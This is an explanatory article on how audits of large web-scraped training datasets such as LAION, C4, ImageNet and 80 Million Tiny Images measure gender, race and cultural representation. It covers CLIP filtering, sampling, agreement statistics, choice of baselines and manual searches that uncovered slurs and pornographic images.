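# Gender, race and culture in large machine learning datasets: how audits find out what the data contain

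## What large machine learning datasets are and what an audit can show

A dataset audit is a systematic examination of what a machine learning dataset contains. Auditors study the data themselves, not only a model trained on them. Developers gather the datasets discussed here automatically from web pages, with little or no human selection of individual items, and use them to train models that write text, recognise pictures or generate them. One of the best known is LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million image links with captions, released in 2021. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector over the images and then a classifier over the nearly 200 million figures large enough to judge. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women; the rest were unclear or showed several people at once. This was the first such count for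 the whole dataset, four years after its release.

A scraped dataset comes with no demographic records. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) released *LAION-5B*, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and filled in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and contents. They answered that the dataset has no markers for subpopulations, such as age or gender, though one might sometimes deduce them from a picture and its caption. Nobody notified the people in the pictures. No paid annotators looked through the items, and they could hardly have done so at this size. MS-COCO, an older dataset that people annotated by hand, has 330,000 examples.

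### How an image gets into a dataset

Schuhmann and colleagues describe how LAION-5B was built from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month, each with around three billion pages. A hospital's page in that archive might, for example, include a photograph of two nurses with the alt-text "night shift team, ward 4". Alt-text is a short description that browsers show when they cannot display a picture and that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. LAION's software collects the link to the image and its alt-text, and skips images that have none. A language detector sorts the alt-text into English, another language, or no clear language. The software then downloads the picture and drops the pair if the alt-text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes.

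Most candidates fall at the next step, which uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers), the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, and OpenAI trained them together so that an image and a fitting caption end up pointing in similar directions. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the image vector *u* and the text vector *v*:

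cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cut-offs used in practice are far below 1. LAION-5B kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the latter. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) had chosen 0.3 for the earlier dataset after looking at examples. If the nurses' photograph scores 0.29, it is included in the later dataset but not the earlier one.

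This rule alone cut some 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) calls the two sides of the cut the raw dataset and the filtered dataset. An auditor who has only the filtered dataset cannot see what the score removed. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI had trained CLIP itself on about 400 million web pairs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI found these pairs by searching for some 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI never released that collection, so a model with undisclosed training data determined the contents of a public dataset. LAION's makers concede that they took over CLIP's biases, which may include biases between groups of people.

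For each picture, LAION publishes a table row containing an identifier, the link, the caption, the picture's height and width, the CLIP score, and scores for watermarks and sexual content. Nobody asked who the nurses are at any stage, and the caption "night shift team" doesn't identify them.

### How a web page gets into a text dataset

Most text datasets start from the same archive, Common Crawl. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, took 96 of its snapshots and first extracted the running text from each page, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. They used a list of web addresses to remove adult sites, then removed pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English. Further rules removed repetitive or garbled text, and a final round of filtering and deduplication (the removal of copies and near-copies) left 15 trillion tokens, the words and word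 fragments that a language model processes.

A hospital's page on visiting hours would probably stay in the dataset if it were in English, but it would not if it were in Welsh. About 40% of documents meet the threshold for English, and *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how the other 60% became the starting point for a separate multilingual dataset.

Developers normally discard most of the documents they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model with openly documented training data, describes an initial pool of 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language reduced the pool to 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication reduced it to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. The developers then sorted these by topic and quality and changed the proportions, giving much more weight to science and software. An audit of the initial pool and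 an audit of the final training mix could therefore produce different findings about the same model.

Developers also disagree on the rules for filtering text. The makers of C4, a widely used English dataset from 2019, kept only pages with an English probability of at least 0.99. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that they also removed lines without closing punctuation, documents with fewer than five sentences, and every document containing any word from a list of obscene terms (a blocklist). Even the rules on punctuation and sentence counts may affect some groups more than others, because people write differently. A page that mixes English with Spanish could easily score between 0.65 and 0.99, which is too low for C4.

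### Presence, portrayal and material that should not be there

Auditors examine who is in the resulting data, how the data portray them, and whether the data contain material that nobody should have collected.

Who is present is a matter of composition, the share of a dataset's items in which each group appears. Portrayal is harder to pin down, and auditors usually approach it through association: how much more or less often a group appears with a word, topic or tone than its overall share predicts. Girrbach and colleagues express this as a relative change, which one can write as

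Δ = (share of the group among items with the word) / (share of the group overall) − 1

Suppose women make up 40% of the people in a dataset and 60% of the people in images with "nurse" in the caption. Then Δ is 0.6 / 0.4 − 1 = 0.5, meaning women's share of the pictured nurses is 50% higher than their share of the whole dataset. If someone then adds pictures of women until they make up half the dataset, and 90% of the pictured nurses are now women, Δ rises to 0.8. A dataset can therefore contain equal numbers of women and men but still portray them unequally, so a result about numbers should not be read as a result about portrayal, or the reverse.

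Proportions are less useful when the concern is illegal images, or sexual images published without the subject's consent. Even a tiny share of these matters, so the auditor has to find the individual images. Schuhmann and colleagues flagged about 3% of LAION-5B's images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. They tried to remove illegal content, but they tagged offensive material and kept it so that researchers could study it. They warned that automatic filters miss some harmful images and wrongly remove others.

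### Representational harm and worse performance

Auditors care how datasets portray people because portrayal can itself do harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, describes representational harm in terms of beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies. It lists stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and presenting social categories as facts of nature. In one of its examples, the word "arrest" appeared in a larger percentage of online adverts when someone searched for first names common among Black people than when they searched for names common among white people.

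Worse performance for a group is a separate problem, which the review calls quality-of-service harm. In speech recognition, the standard example, one study in the review found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. This harm falls on people who use the system, whereas an image generator's depictions of a group can harm members who have never used it. Having too few examples of a group in the training data may contribute to both problems, so the same count can appear in arguments about either one.

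Representational harm is hard to measure. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) treats its types as theoretical constructs, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe, and researchers do not agree on the constructs. In that paper, erasing means failing to recognise people, attributes or artefacts that belong to a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) also uses the term for portraying different groups as more alike than they are. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) points out that measuring erasure in this sense requires examining how far a text homogenises people. If a dataset had many photographs of Indigenous people, nearly all in ceremonial dress, a head count would find no erasure, but comparing the pictures might find a good deal.

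To count people by gender or race, auditors must assign each person a perceived gender or race. These labels are based on appearance and may not match how the person identifies. According to the 2022 review, this practice is likely to harden social categories, whether human raters or models do the labeling. Girrbach and colleagues partly accept this objection. They present their labels as descriptions of appearance only, and share the gender and race labels only on request and under conditions. There is no obvious other way to count 200 million strangers, but the labels can still cause harm.

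### Classifiers, thresholds and agreement

No team can look at hundreds of millions of images, so nearly every large audit relies on classifiers. A classifier gives each item a score, and the auditor picks a threshold above which the item counts as a case. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed cases but increases the number of false positives, which are items wrongly counted as cases. Girrbach and colleagues kept their person detector's default threshold of 0.25, which is fairly low, because they preferred that it draw extra boxes rather than miss people. A human annotator then checked 200 images. In 10% the detector had drawn a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed at least one person.

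Errors of that size can badly distort an audit's count of rare material, though they matter little when the material is common. Suppose one text in a thousand is hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of the hateful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million texts, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Only about one flagged text in twelve is hateful, and there are about eleven times as many flagged texts as hateful ones.

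To know whether a classifier is right, auditors compare its labels with those of people, and the labels of several people with one another. Plain percentages flatter everyone here, because two raters who mostly say "male" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

where *Po* is the agreement that the raters reached and *Pe* the agreement to expect by chance. For *Pe*, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds up the products. Say two people label 100 photographs, each calls 80 of them male and 20 female, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0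 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In a check of 648 images from LAION-400M, agreement (kappa) on perceived race was 0.638 between the classifier and humans, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. It seems fair to read this both as evidence that the classifier performs well and as a sign that perceived race is hard to measure reliably. Neither kappa value measures whether the labels match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

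### Auditing the data and auditing the model

Testing the finished model may be easier than auditing its training data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case for doing so. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings, and these models may differ in accuracy and fairness. Counting captions therefore cannot show how a particular product will treat people. The paper concludes that an auditor needs, at the very least, to be able to choose inputs for the trained model and observe its outputs.

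The same paper acknowledges that a trained model does not reveal how its developers worked or why, but that examining the data can show how they collected it, cleaned it and protected privacy. Some facts can be found only in the data. An illegal image is in the dataset whether or not any model ever reproduces something like it, and so is a private photograph used without its subject's consent. A tester cannot reliably tell from a model's answers what a filter removed. Testing is also a poor guide to causes. If an image generator draws every nurse as a woman, only the training data can show whether the captions and pictures already had that pattern or whether training made it stronger. Post-training further complicates the testing of language models. It follows pretraining, the first training on very large data, and shapes how the model responds. A model may learn during post-training to avoid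 a slur that occurs thousands of times in its pretraining data.

An auditor can establish what a dataset contains only if the data are open, and mostly they are not. Penedo and colleagues observe that developers often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets, and that many models with public parameters are released without their pretraining data. LAION's datasets are open and remain the most common basis for open replications of CLIP, which largely explains why so many audits of image data examine them.

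## Setting up an audit: access, sampling and comparison

An audit starts from a harm, because the harm determines what to count. An auditor who fears that an image generator will sexualise lesbians needs a different measurement from one who fears that a speech recogniser will fail older speakers. The auditor then has to find out which data are accessible, draw a sample, and choose a baseline distribution to compare the result with, and any of these steps can change the finding.

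### From a risk to a decision about the data

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for this planning in *SoUnD Framework*. They worked at Google and wrote for teams that must decide whether and how to use a scraped dataset. They group the possible analyses under three questions: who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. The first covers faces, names, pronouns, dialect and identity terms (words that name a social group). The second covers topics, sexual or violent content, and where and when the pages appeared. Crossing every "who" with every "what" would produce far more results than anyone could use, so they advise auditors to begin with general questions, such as whether the data depict people at all, and to go into detail where there is a known risk.

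The auditor fills in a short card for each analysis, giving the task, the object, the effort, the dependencies, the output and the action. The object is either the raw data or the output of a classifier. A count of pronouns comes straight from the text, but a count of people by perceived age includes any mistakes the age classifier makes. The dependencies are the word lists or classifiers the auditor needs first, which may not exist. In 2023 Díaz and colleagues knew of no comprehensive classifier for dialects and no reliable automatic way to find hateful symbols in images. Their effort ratings assume English and Western data, and they expect the work to be harder with other data.

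One example uses LAION-400M. Earlier research had found that queer identity terms often occur near sexually explicit topics in text, so a model trained on such data might generate sexual pictures that nobody asked for. The audit measures how often captions containing each term accompany an image that a classifier scores as sexual. Sexual topics were prominent for several of the terms. Deciding what to do is harder, because removing sexual content could remove nearly half of the instances of some terms, and a filter meant to prevent a demeaning portrayal would then make the group much rarer in the data. The team could rebalance the data after filtering, or keep the images and tag them so that a model learns to recognise sexual content without producing it.

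The right action also depends on a team's budget and whether it can change the data. In C4, terms for old age occurred 110,000 times, often with words such as "dementia" and "frail". A team with a budget could collect more text about older people and train test models with and without it. Deleting the worst passages is cheaper but further reduces the already small amount of text about older people. A team that cannot change the data can still warn users or test the finished model for the same pattern.

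In the version of the framework published in 2024, Díaz and colleagues add a count of gendered pronouns in C4, which has just under 50 million female and about 80 million male pronouns. They give no figure for nonbinary people because they had no reliable way to tell singular "they" from plural. They call all these examples toy demonstrations. Their framework is a good guide to what to measure, but they deliberately set no threshold at which a skew like this one becomes a problem.

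### Which data an auditor can reach

Anyone with the equipment can repeat an audit of C4 or LAION-400M, but the training data of the leading commercial models are mostly closed. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 among the models whose users cannot check the training data for bias or criticise how the developers built them. Llama 2 is on the list even though Meta released the model itself for download. The developers of the Olmo models, by contrast, release the data as well. Some developers of closed models publish their own analyses. Google's researchers analysed gender, race and religion in the training data of the language model PaLM in 2022, but outsiders cannot repeat that work.

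Published audits cover a few open datasets in detail but reveal very little about the data behind the most widely used models. Open datasets such as C4 and LAION are a reasonable guide to closed ones up to a point, since both kinds draw on the web. But filtering can remove more than nine tenths of what a developer collects, and nobody outside the company knows a closed dataset's filters. A skew in C4 is therefore grounds to suspect, but not to conclude, that a closed dataset has a similar one. The difference in access is also rather unfair to open developers, who are criticised for problems that their competitors may share and can keep private. Disclosure laws may reduce this difference somewhat.

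### Vanished links, storage and computing

An open dataset may be incomplete by the time an auditor downloads it. LAION distributes links to pictures, and some of those pictures disappear from the web. Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, about a year after its release, and recovered 90.7% of the image-text pairs. They considered this sufficient for general conclusions, and it probably is for large groups, but the uncertainty can be considerable for small ones. If a group appears in 10% of the recovered pairs, its share of the original list could in principle be anything from 9.1% to 18.4%, depending on who was in the missing pictures.

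Those extremes are very unlikely, but links do not always disappear at random. When a photo-sharing site closes, for example, all its users' pictures go with it. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Some worried about broken links and changes in platform ownership, which can unbalance a dataset that was balanced on release. Auditors should therefore record when they downloaded the data and how much they recovered.

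At an assumed 25 kilobytes per picture, the roughly 376 million recovered pairs fill more than 9 terabytes, which is affordable for a laboratory but awkward for a student. Computing is a bigger obstacle than storage. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each of about 200 million people. At ten descriptions a second, a single processor would need 231 days, so they used a supercomputing centre and a second research cluster. Few groups outside universities and companies have such support, so most auditors have to work with samples.

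### How many items to sample

A random sample can stand in for the full dataset, as it did when researchers looked for hate speech in LAION's captions, provided it is large enough. If every item has the same chance of selection, the number needed is

n = *z*² *p* (1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the largest error the auditor will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that level, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the accepted error.

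Suppose that 0.1% of captions are hateful and the auditor wants to estimate this share to within a tenth of its value, between 0.09% and 0.11%. Then *p* is 0.001, *e* is 0.0001, and n is 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.00000001, which gives a sample of about 384,000 captions. The auditor needs almost the same number whether the dataset has 400 million captions or 5 billion. Measuring a share close to 50% to within five percentage points takes only about 384 items.

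The sample has to be so large because precision depends on the number of hateful captions in it, and 384,000 random captions contain only about 384. An auditor who wants the same precision for captions that mention a particular group needs 384,000 captions about that group. If 1% of captions mention the group, the auditor would have to draw 38.4 million captions at random to get that many.

It takes less work to sample the group more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, credit the statistician Jerzy Neyman with helping to establish this approach in 1934. Items can have unequal chances of selection as long as the auditor knows those chances and weights the results accordingly. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 captions that mention the group and 10,000 that do not, and finds 200 hateful captions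 in the first set and 10 in the second. The raw rate is 210 in 20,000, or 1.05%. If the group appears in 1% of all captions, the weighted rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. This method works well when a word search can identify the group across the whole dataset, but less well for perceived race, because a classifier must first process every image.

Sampling in clusters also increases the number needed. The formula assumes that the auditor draws single items from the whole dataset, but taking many pages from each of several selected websites is often easier. Pages from one website resemble one another, and a forum with one hateful thread probably has others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of items from each site and *ρ* is how alike items from the same site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1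 for identical. With 20 captions per site and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the auditor needs about 750,000 captions. If the 20 captions from each site were identical, the factor would be 20.

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance but not the classifier's mistakes. In a sample of 384,000, the hate speech classifier from the earlier example would flag roughly 4,200 captions, and people would have to read them all to find the 350 or so that are hateful. Reading thousands of slurs is unpleasant, and looking at violent or sexual pictures for hours can be distressing. A sensible plan limits how much each reviewer sees in a day, blurs images until the reviewer chooses to look, and lets reviewers stop.

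### What "representative" means

A random sample of LAION-400M is representative of that dataset, but not necessarily of the web, let alone humanity. The word "representative" has caused confusion for over a century. Chasalow and Levy recount that Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a partial survey could be an "approximate miniature" of a population, and that some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Neyman later applied the word to the sampling method instead of the sample, so a representative method could produce a deliberately lopsided sample. Chasalow and Levy also point out that no sample can match its population on every variable at once.

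*Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, distinguishes three current uses of the word "representative". A sample may be called representative because every unit had a known, non-zero chance of inclusion, because it has enough members of every relevant subgroup, or because it suits the question at hand. Scraped datasets such as LAION fail the first test, because people who have never appeared online had no chance of inclusion and nobody knows the chance that any other person's photograph was included. A scraped dataset might pass the second test for some groups, and whether it passes the third depends on the use.

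Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, therefore want anyone who calls a dataset representative to specify of what and of whom. They discuss datasets for testing models, including one for a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. Random Portuguese text from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian and might include too little from Angola or Mozambique to test the detector on the Portuguese used there. Offensive words also differ between countries. For example, "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Even a dataset that matched the number of speakers in each country could be a poor test for most of the countries. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) also discusses how to measure how closely a dataset matches what it is meant to represent, which requires a baseline.

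### Choosing a baseline

Suppose an auditor finds that women make up 40% of the people in images with "CEO" in the caption. The auditor could compare that figure with several baselines. An equal split would be 50%, and women are about 49.7% of the world's population. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet, so women are about 48% of internet users. The auditor could also use the dataset's overall composition. In LAION-400M, for example, women are about 45.5% of the people whom the classifier labelled as men or women. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, cite labour statistics that put women at 33.0% of chief executives in the United States.

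| Baseline | Women's share | 40% relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20% too low |
| World population | 49.7% | 20% too low |
| Web users | 48% | 17% too low |
| All people in LAION-400M | 45.5% | 12% too low |
| US chief executives | 33.0% | 21% too high |

The same 40% under-represents women by four baselines and over-represents them by the fifth. The first three baselines are close together for gender but can differ widely for countries, because internet use varies with income. ITU puts it at 93% in high-income countries, 32% in low-income ones and 76% worldwide. Low-income countries' share of web users is therefore only about 42% of their share of the world's population. A dataset could match web users perfectly and still contain fewer than half as many people from these countries as their population would suggest.

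Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which describes what a population looks like, from a target, which describes what the results should look like. They study the people that language models invent, but the distinction applies equally to datasets. They argue that using the current workforce as a target commits the evaluator to reproducing the effects of unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. That may be appropriate for simulating a workforce, but the choice has to be justified. For prompts about an invented person in a named country, they use the country's resident population as the target, and they acknowledge that this choice also rests on assumptions. The choice of target matters a good deal in practice, since replacing their population targets with equal shares changed the measured gap by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, on a scale from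 0 to 1.

The labour statistics can still show whether a dataset exaggerates an existing gap. Girrbach and colleagues' measure of association uses the dataset's overall composition as its baseline, so it cannot reveal that a group is scarce throughout the dataset. If women were 10% of the people shown with every word, the measure would be zero for every word. An auditor can reasonably report more than one comparison, but should say which question each one answers.

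An audit that compares a dataset with official statistics should give the date of those statistics and say whom they cover, because the choice of baseline can change the result. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million invented Korean profiles released by the chip company NVIDIA. They compared the profiles' mix of sex, age and province with official figures using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026 but 0.56 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Song and Hong note that 1.81 points is the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people. By the same formula, 0.56 points corresponds to a survey of about 30,600.

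### Defining "diverse" before claiming it

Dataset makers often describe their data as diverse, which is even vaguer than "representative". Zhao and colleagues' position paper reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. Some makers meant variety in weather or clothing, while others meant variety in ethnicity, writing style or the backgrounds of the annotators. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Zhao and colleagues argue that makers should treat diversity as social scientists treat any abstract concept, by defining it, choosing observable indicators, and checking that the indicators are consistent and measure the concept as defined.

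The makers of one dataset in Zhao and colleagues' review wanted geographic diversity because earlier collections leaned towards America and Europe, so they employed photographers in 63 countries, a claim that an auditor can check. By contrast, a collection of English tweets that its makers called diverse drew on the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and left out English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore. Zhao and colleagues also warn against assuming that a bigger dataset is more diverse.

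*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers still do not always make clear which definition of diversity they use. Software can now calculate a diversity score for a collection of texts, but the score measures how much the texts differ, which may have little to do with the people in them. *emb-diversity* (2026) is one such tool. Its developers tested it on 1,000 lines of news, then replaced some of the news in steps with an equal number of lines of other material, such as research abstracts and code. Two of the tool's three default scores rose at every step and the third at nearly every step, though nobody had added text by or about any particular group.

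## Searching labels, captions and images by hand

An auditor can search a dataset by hand, with hardly any computing, by reading through the list of labels, searching the captions for chosen words, and looking at the matching images. Researchers first found slurs and pornography this way in image datasets that others had been using for years.

### ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet is a collection of 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, which its makers first presented in 2009. Other papers had cited it more than 76,000 times by November 2024, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. The makers typed each noun into several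 image search engines and paid crowdworkers to click on the pictures that showed it. This works well for a noun like "Burmese cat", but the makers also used the same process for WordNet's thousands of nouns for people.

For *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford, a researcher, and Paglen, an artist, read the hierarchy from the top down to single pictures. They found racist and misogynistic slurs, as well as categories such as "failure", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac". A child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane had the label "snob". They also object to labels that aren't offensive. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, for example, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from appearance. They argue that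 deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones cannot make such a dataset neutral, because somebody still decides what a picture of a person means.

Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, which labelled any face a visitor uploaded. In Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019), the ImageNet team responded that the dataset "deserves to be critically examined".

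The team had begun its own review in 2018. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) went through all 2,832 person categories. Twelve graduate students from four countries first marked each label as offensive, sensitive or safe. Sensitive labels, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist", may offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, though they are not insults. The team told the students to mark a label as unsafe if in doubt, and the answer sheet had every label marked "offensive" by default. The students judged 1,593 labels unsafe.

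Yang and colleagues then looked for labels that a photograph cannot show, such as "philanthropist". Crowdworkers rated the 1,239 remaining labels from 1 to 5 for how easily the word calls up a mental image, with an average of about nine ratings per label. The researchers mixed in 20 words with obvious answers to catch careless workers. Only 158 labels averaged 4 or more.

| Judgement | Categories | Images |
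|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

They planned to delete the unsafe categories and advised against training models on the ones that are hard to picture. Together, these two groups make up 2,674 categories, or 94% of the total. In a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen applauded the planned removal as a first step but questioned how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper problems.

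Yang and colleagues report some odd ratings. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, perhaps because workers thought of their own daughters, though every woman is a daughter and the word does not distinguish a photograph of one woman from a photograph of another. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the rarer word. Search engines add a further distortion because they favour the most distinctive pictures. A search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume, and crowdworkers then confirm that the pictures fit.

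Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was more accurate on labels that are easy to picture (63.8%) than on the others (53.0%), but the correlation between accuracy and how easy a label is to picture was weak (0.23). It reached 89% accuracy on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts rather than people. High accuracy on a label is therefore poor evidence that the label makes sense.

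The ImageNet team released the reduced dataset in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, looked through the pictures that remained. They found that the "sleeper" category included people photographed without their knowledge on trains and in bed, and that "model" contained almost entirely sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. They complain that Yang and colleagues never define "safe". This seems slightly unfair, as the students' instructions define both offensive and sensitive labels and give examples. But the students judged only the words, so harmful pictures could remain under labels they considered safe.

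### Slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from 2008, also took its labels from WordNet. Its makers searched the web for some 75,000 nouns, shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels and kept the search word as the label. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, read the list of labels, found racist and misogynistic slurs, and charted the number of pictures under each. As far as they knew, nobody had audited the dataset in the twelve years since its release. They also found that Tencent ML-Images, a newer Chinese collection, still had at least 315 of the 1,593 person categories that the ImageNet team had judged unsafe.

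The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it in the summer of 2020, after press coverage of the audit, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that the dataset was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to recognise what was in it. That is a good reason not to try to clean up the pictures, but the labels could have been checked, because a list of 75,000 words is short enough to read and WordNet's own definitions describe some of its entries as slurs. ImageNet's makers had used those definitions in 2009 to drop offensive categories, although they missed many.

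Reading labels alone can miss what the images show. Prabhu and Birhane also audited the part of ImageNet that most researchers use, 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition. Only three of these are for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in pictures of objects. They ran a classifier for sexual content over the images, picked five categories with high average scores, all swimwear, underwear or miniskirts, and had volunteers label the pictures by hand. They found about 60 that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or appeared to have been taken without the woman's consent, such as photographs up skirts and voyeuristic pictures from beaches.

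They could easily use a commercial face search engine to match women in such pictures, including teachers and academics, to their real names and professions. They told the curators but published no further details, because doing so would have made the women easier to find. Any audit that publishes examples has to weigh the same risk.

### Ordinary queries in LAION-400M

Scraped datasets have captions instead of a fixed list of labels, so auditors have no list to read through. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M within weeks of its release by typing words into its makers' online search page. They avoided sexual queries and tried adjectives ("big", "small"), nationalities and regions ("Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian"), family words ("aunty", "mummy", and "abuela", Spanish for grandmother) and descriptions of women ("Latina", "Black woman"). All of these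 returned images from pornographic websites. The results included explicit scenes of rape and altered pictures of female celebrities.

The auditors also searched for pairs of terms and single terms that might bring up stereotypes, such as "school girl" and "school boy", "African" and "European", "CEO", and "terrorist". They judged that the results sexualised women and favoured an Anglo-American and European view of the world. This part of the audit relies on screenshots and the auditors' interpretation, so it is harder to assess than the findings on pornography.

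Birhane and colleagues found harmless images with offensive words in their captions, and innocent pictures of schoolgirls captioned with terms that sexual predators search for. A filter that examines only the picture would let these through. The researchers report that the work caused them discomfort, nausea and headaches.

### Did the search tool cause the result?

These searches may overstate how common pornography is in the dataset, because the search page returned the images that CLIP scored as most similar to the query, rather than matching words in captions. If CLIP had learned to associate "Latina" with pornography, it would have put pornography at the top of the page even if most pictures of Latina women in the dataset were harmless. LAION's makers had estimated that under 1% of the images were sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, but 1% of 414 million is about four million, more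 than enough to fill a page of results for almost any query.

Birhane and colleagues found reason to distrust CLIP when they gave it a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The accurate caption, which called her an astronaut, scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so it would have kept only the false caption. An official portrait of Barack Obama scored above 0.3 with a conspiracy theory about his birthplace and below 0.3 with a factual description. Because the captions were invented, these tests show that the filter can score a demeaning or false description higher than an accurate one, but not how often it did so in building the dataset.

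To answer the objection, they searched the captions directly, without CLIP. They took every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" or "Nun", and counted how many had at least one of seven terms in the caption or the image's link: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and an obscenity. They also reported how LAION's own software had tagged the images they counted: unlikely to be unsafe, unsure, or unsafe. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

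| Word | Captions | With a listed term | Of these, tagged "unlikely" | With a listed term and tagged "unsure" or unsafe, as a share of all captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 79% | 7.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 38% | 17.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 59% | 6.8% |

Birhane and colleagues describe their method as a simple check for whether the terms existed in either field, and they do not say that a term had to be a whole word. If the count included terms inside longer words, "hot" would have matched "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", "sex" would have matched "Essex", and "rape" would have matched "drapes". A picture of a Desi wedding would then have counted as sexual because its link led to a folder called "photos".

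Judging by their counts, Birhane and colleagues probably matched the three search words as whole words. If they had looked for "Desi" inside longer words, they would also have found "design", which surely occurs in more than one caption in 12,000. They may not have treated the sexual terms in the same way. LAION's makers said they had set their tag to flag too much rather than too little, yet it marked 79% of the supposedly sexual "Desi" images as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as evidence that the tag is unreliable. It could also mean that the word list caught a lot of harmless captions, and the published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

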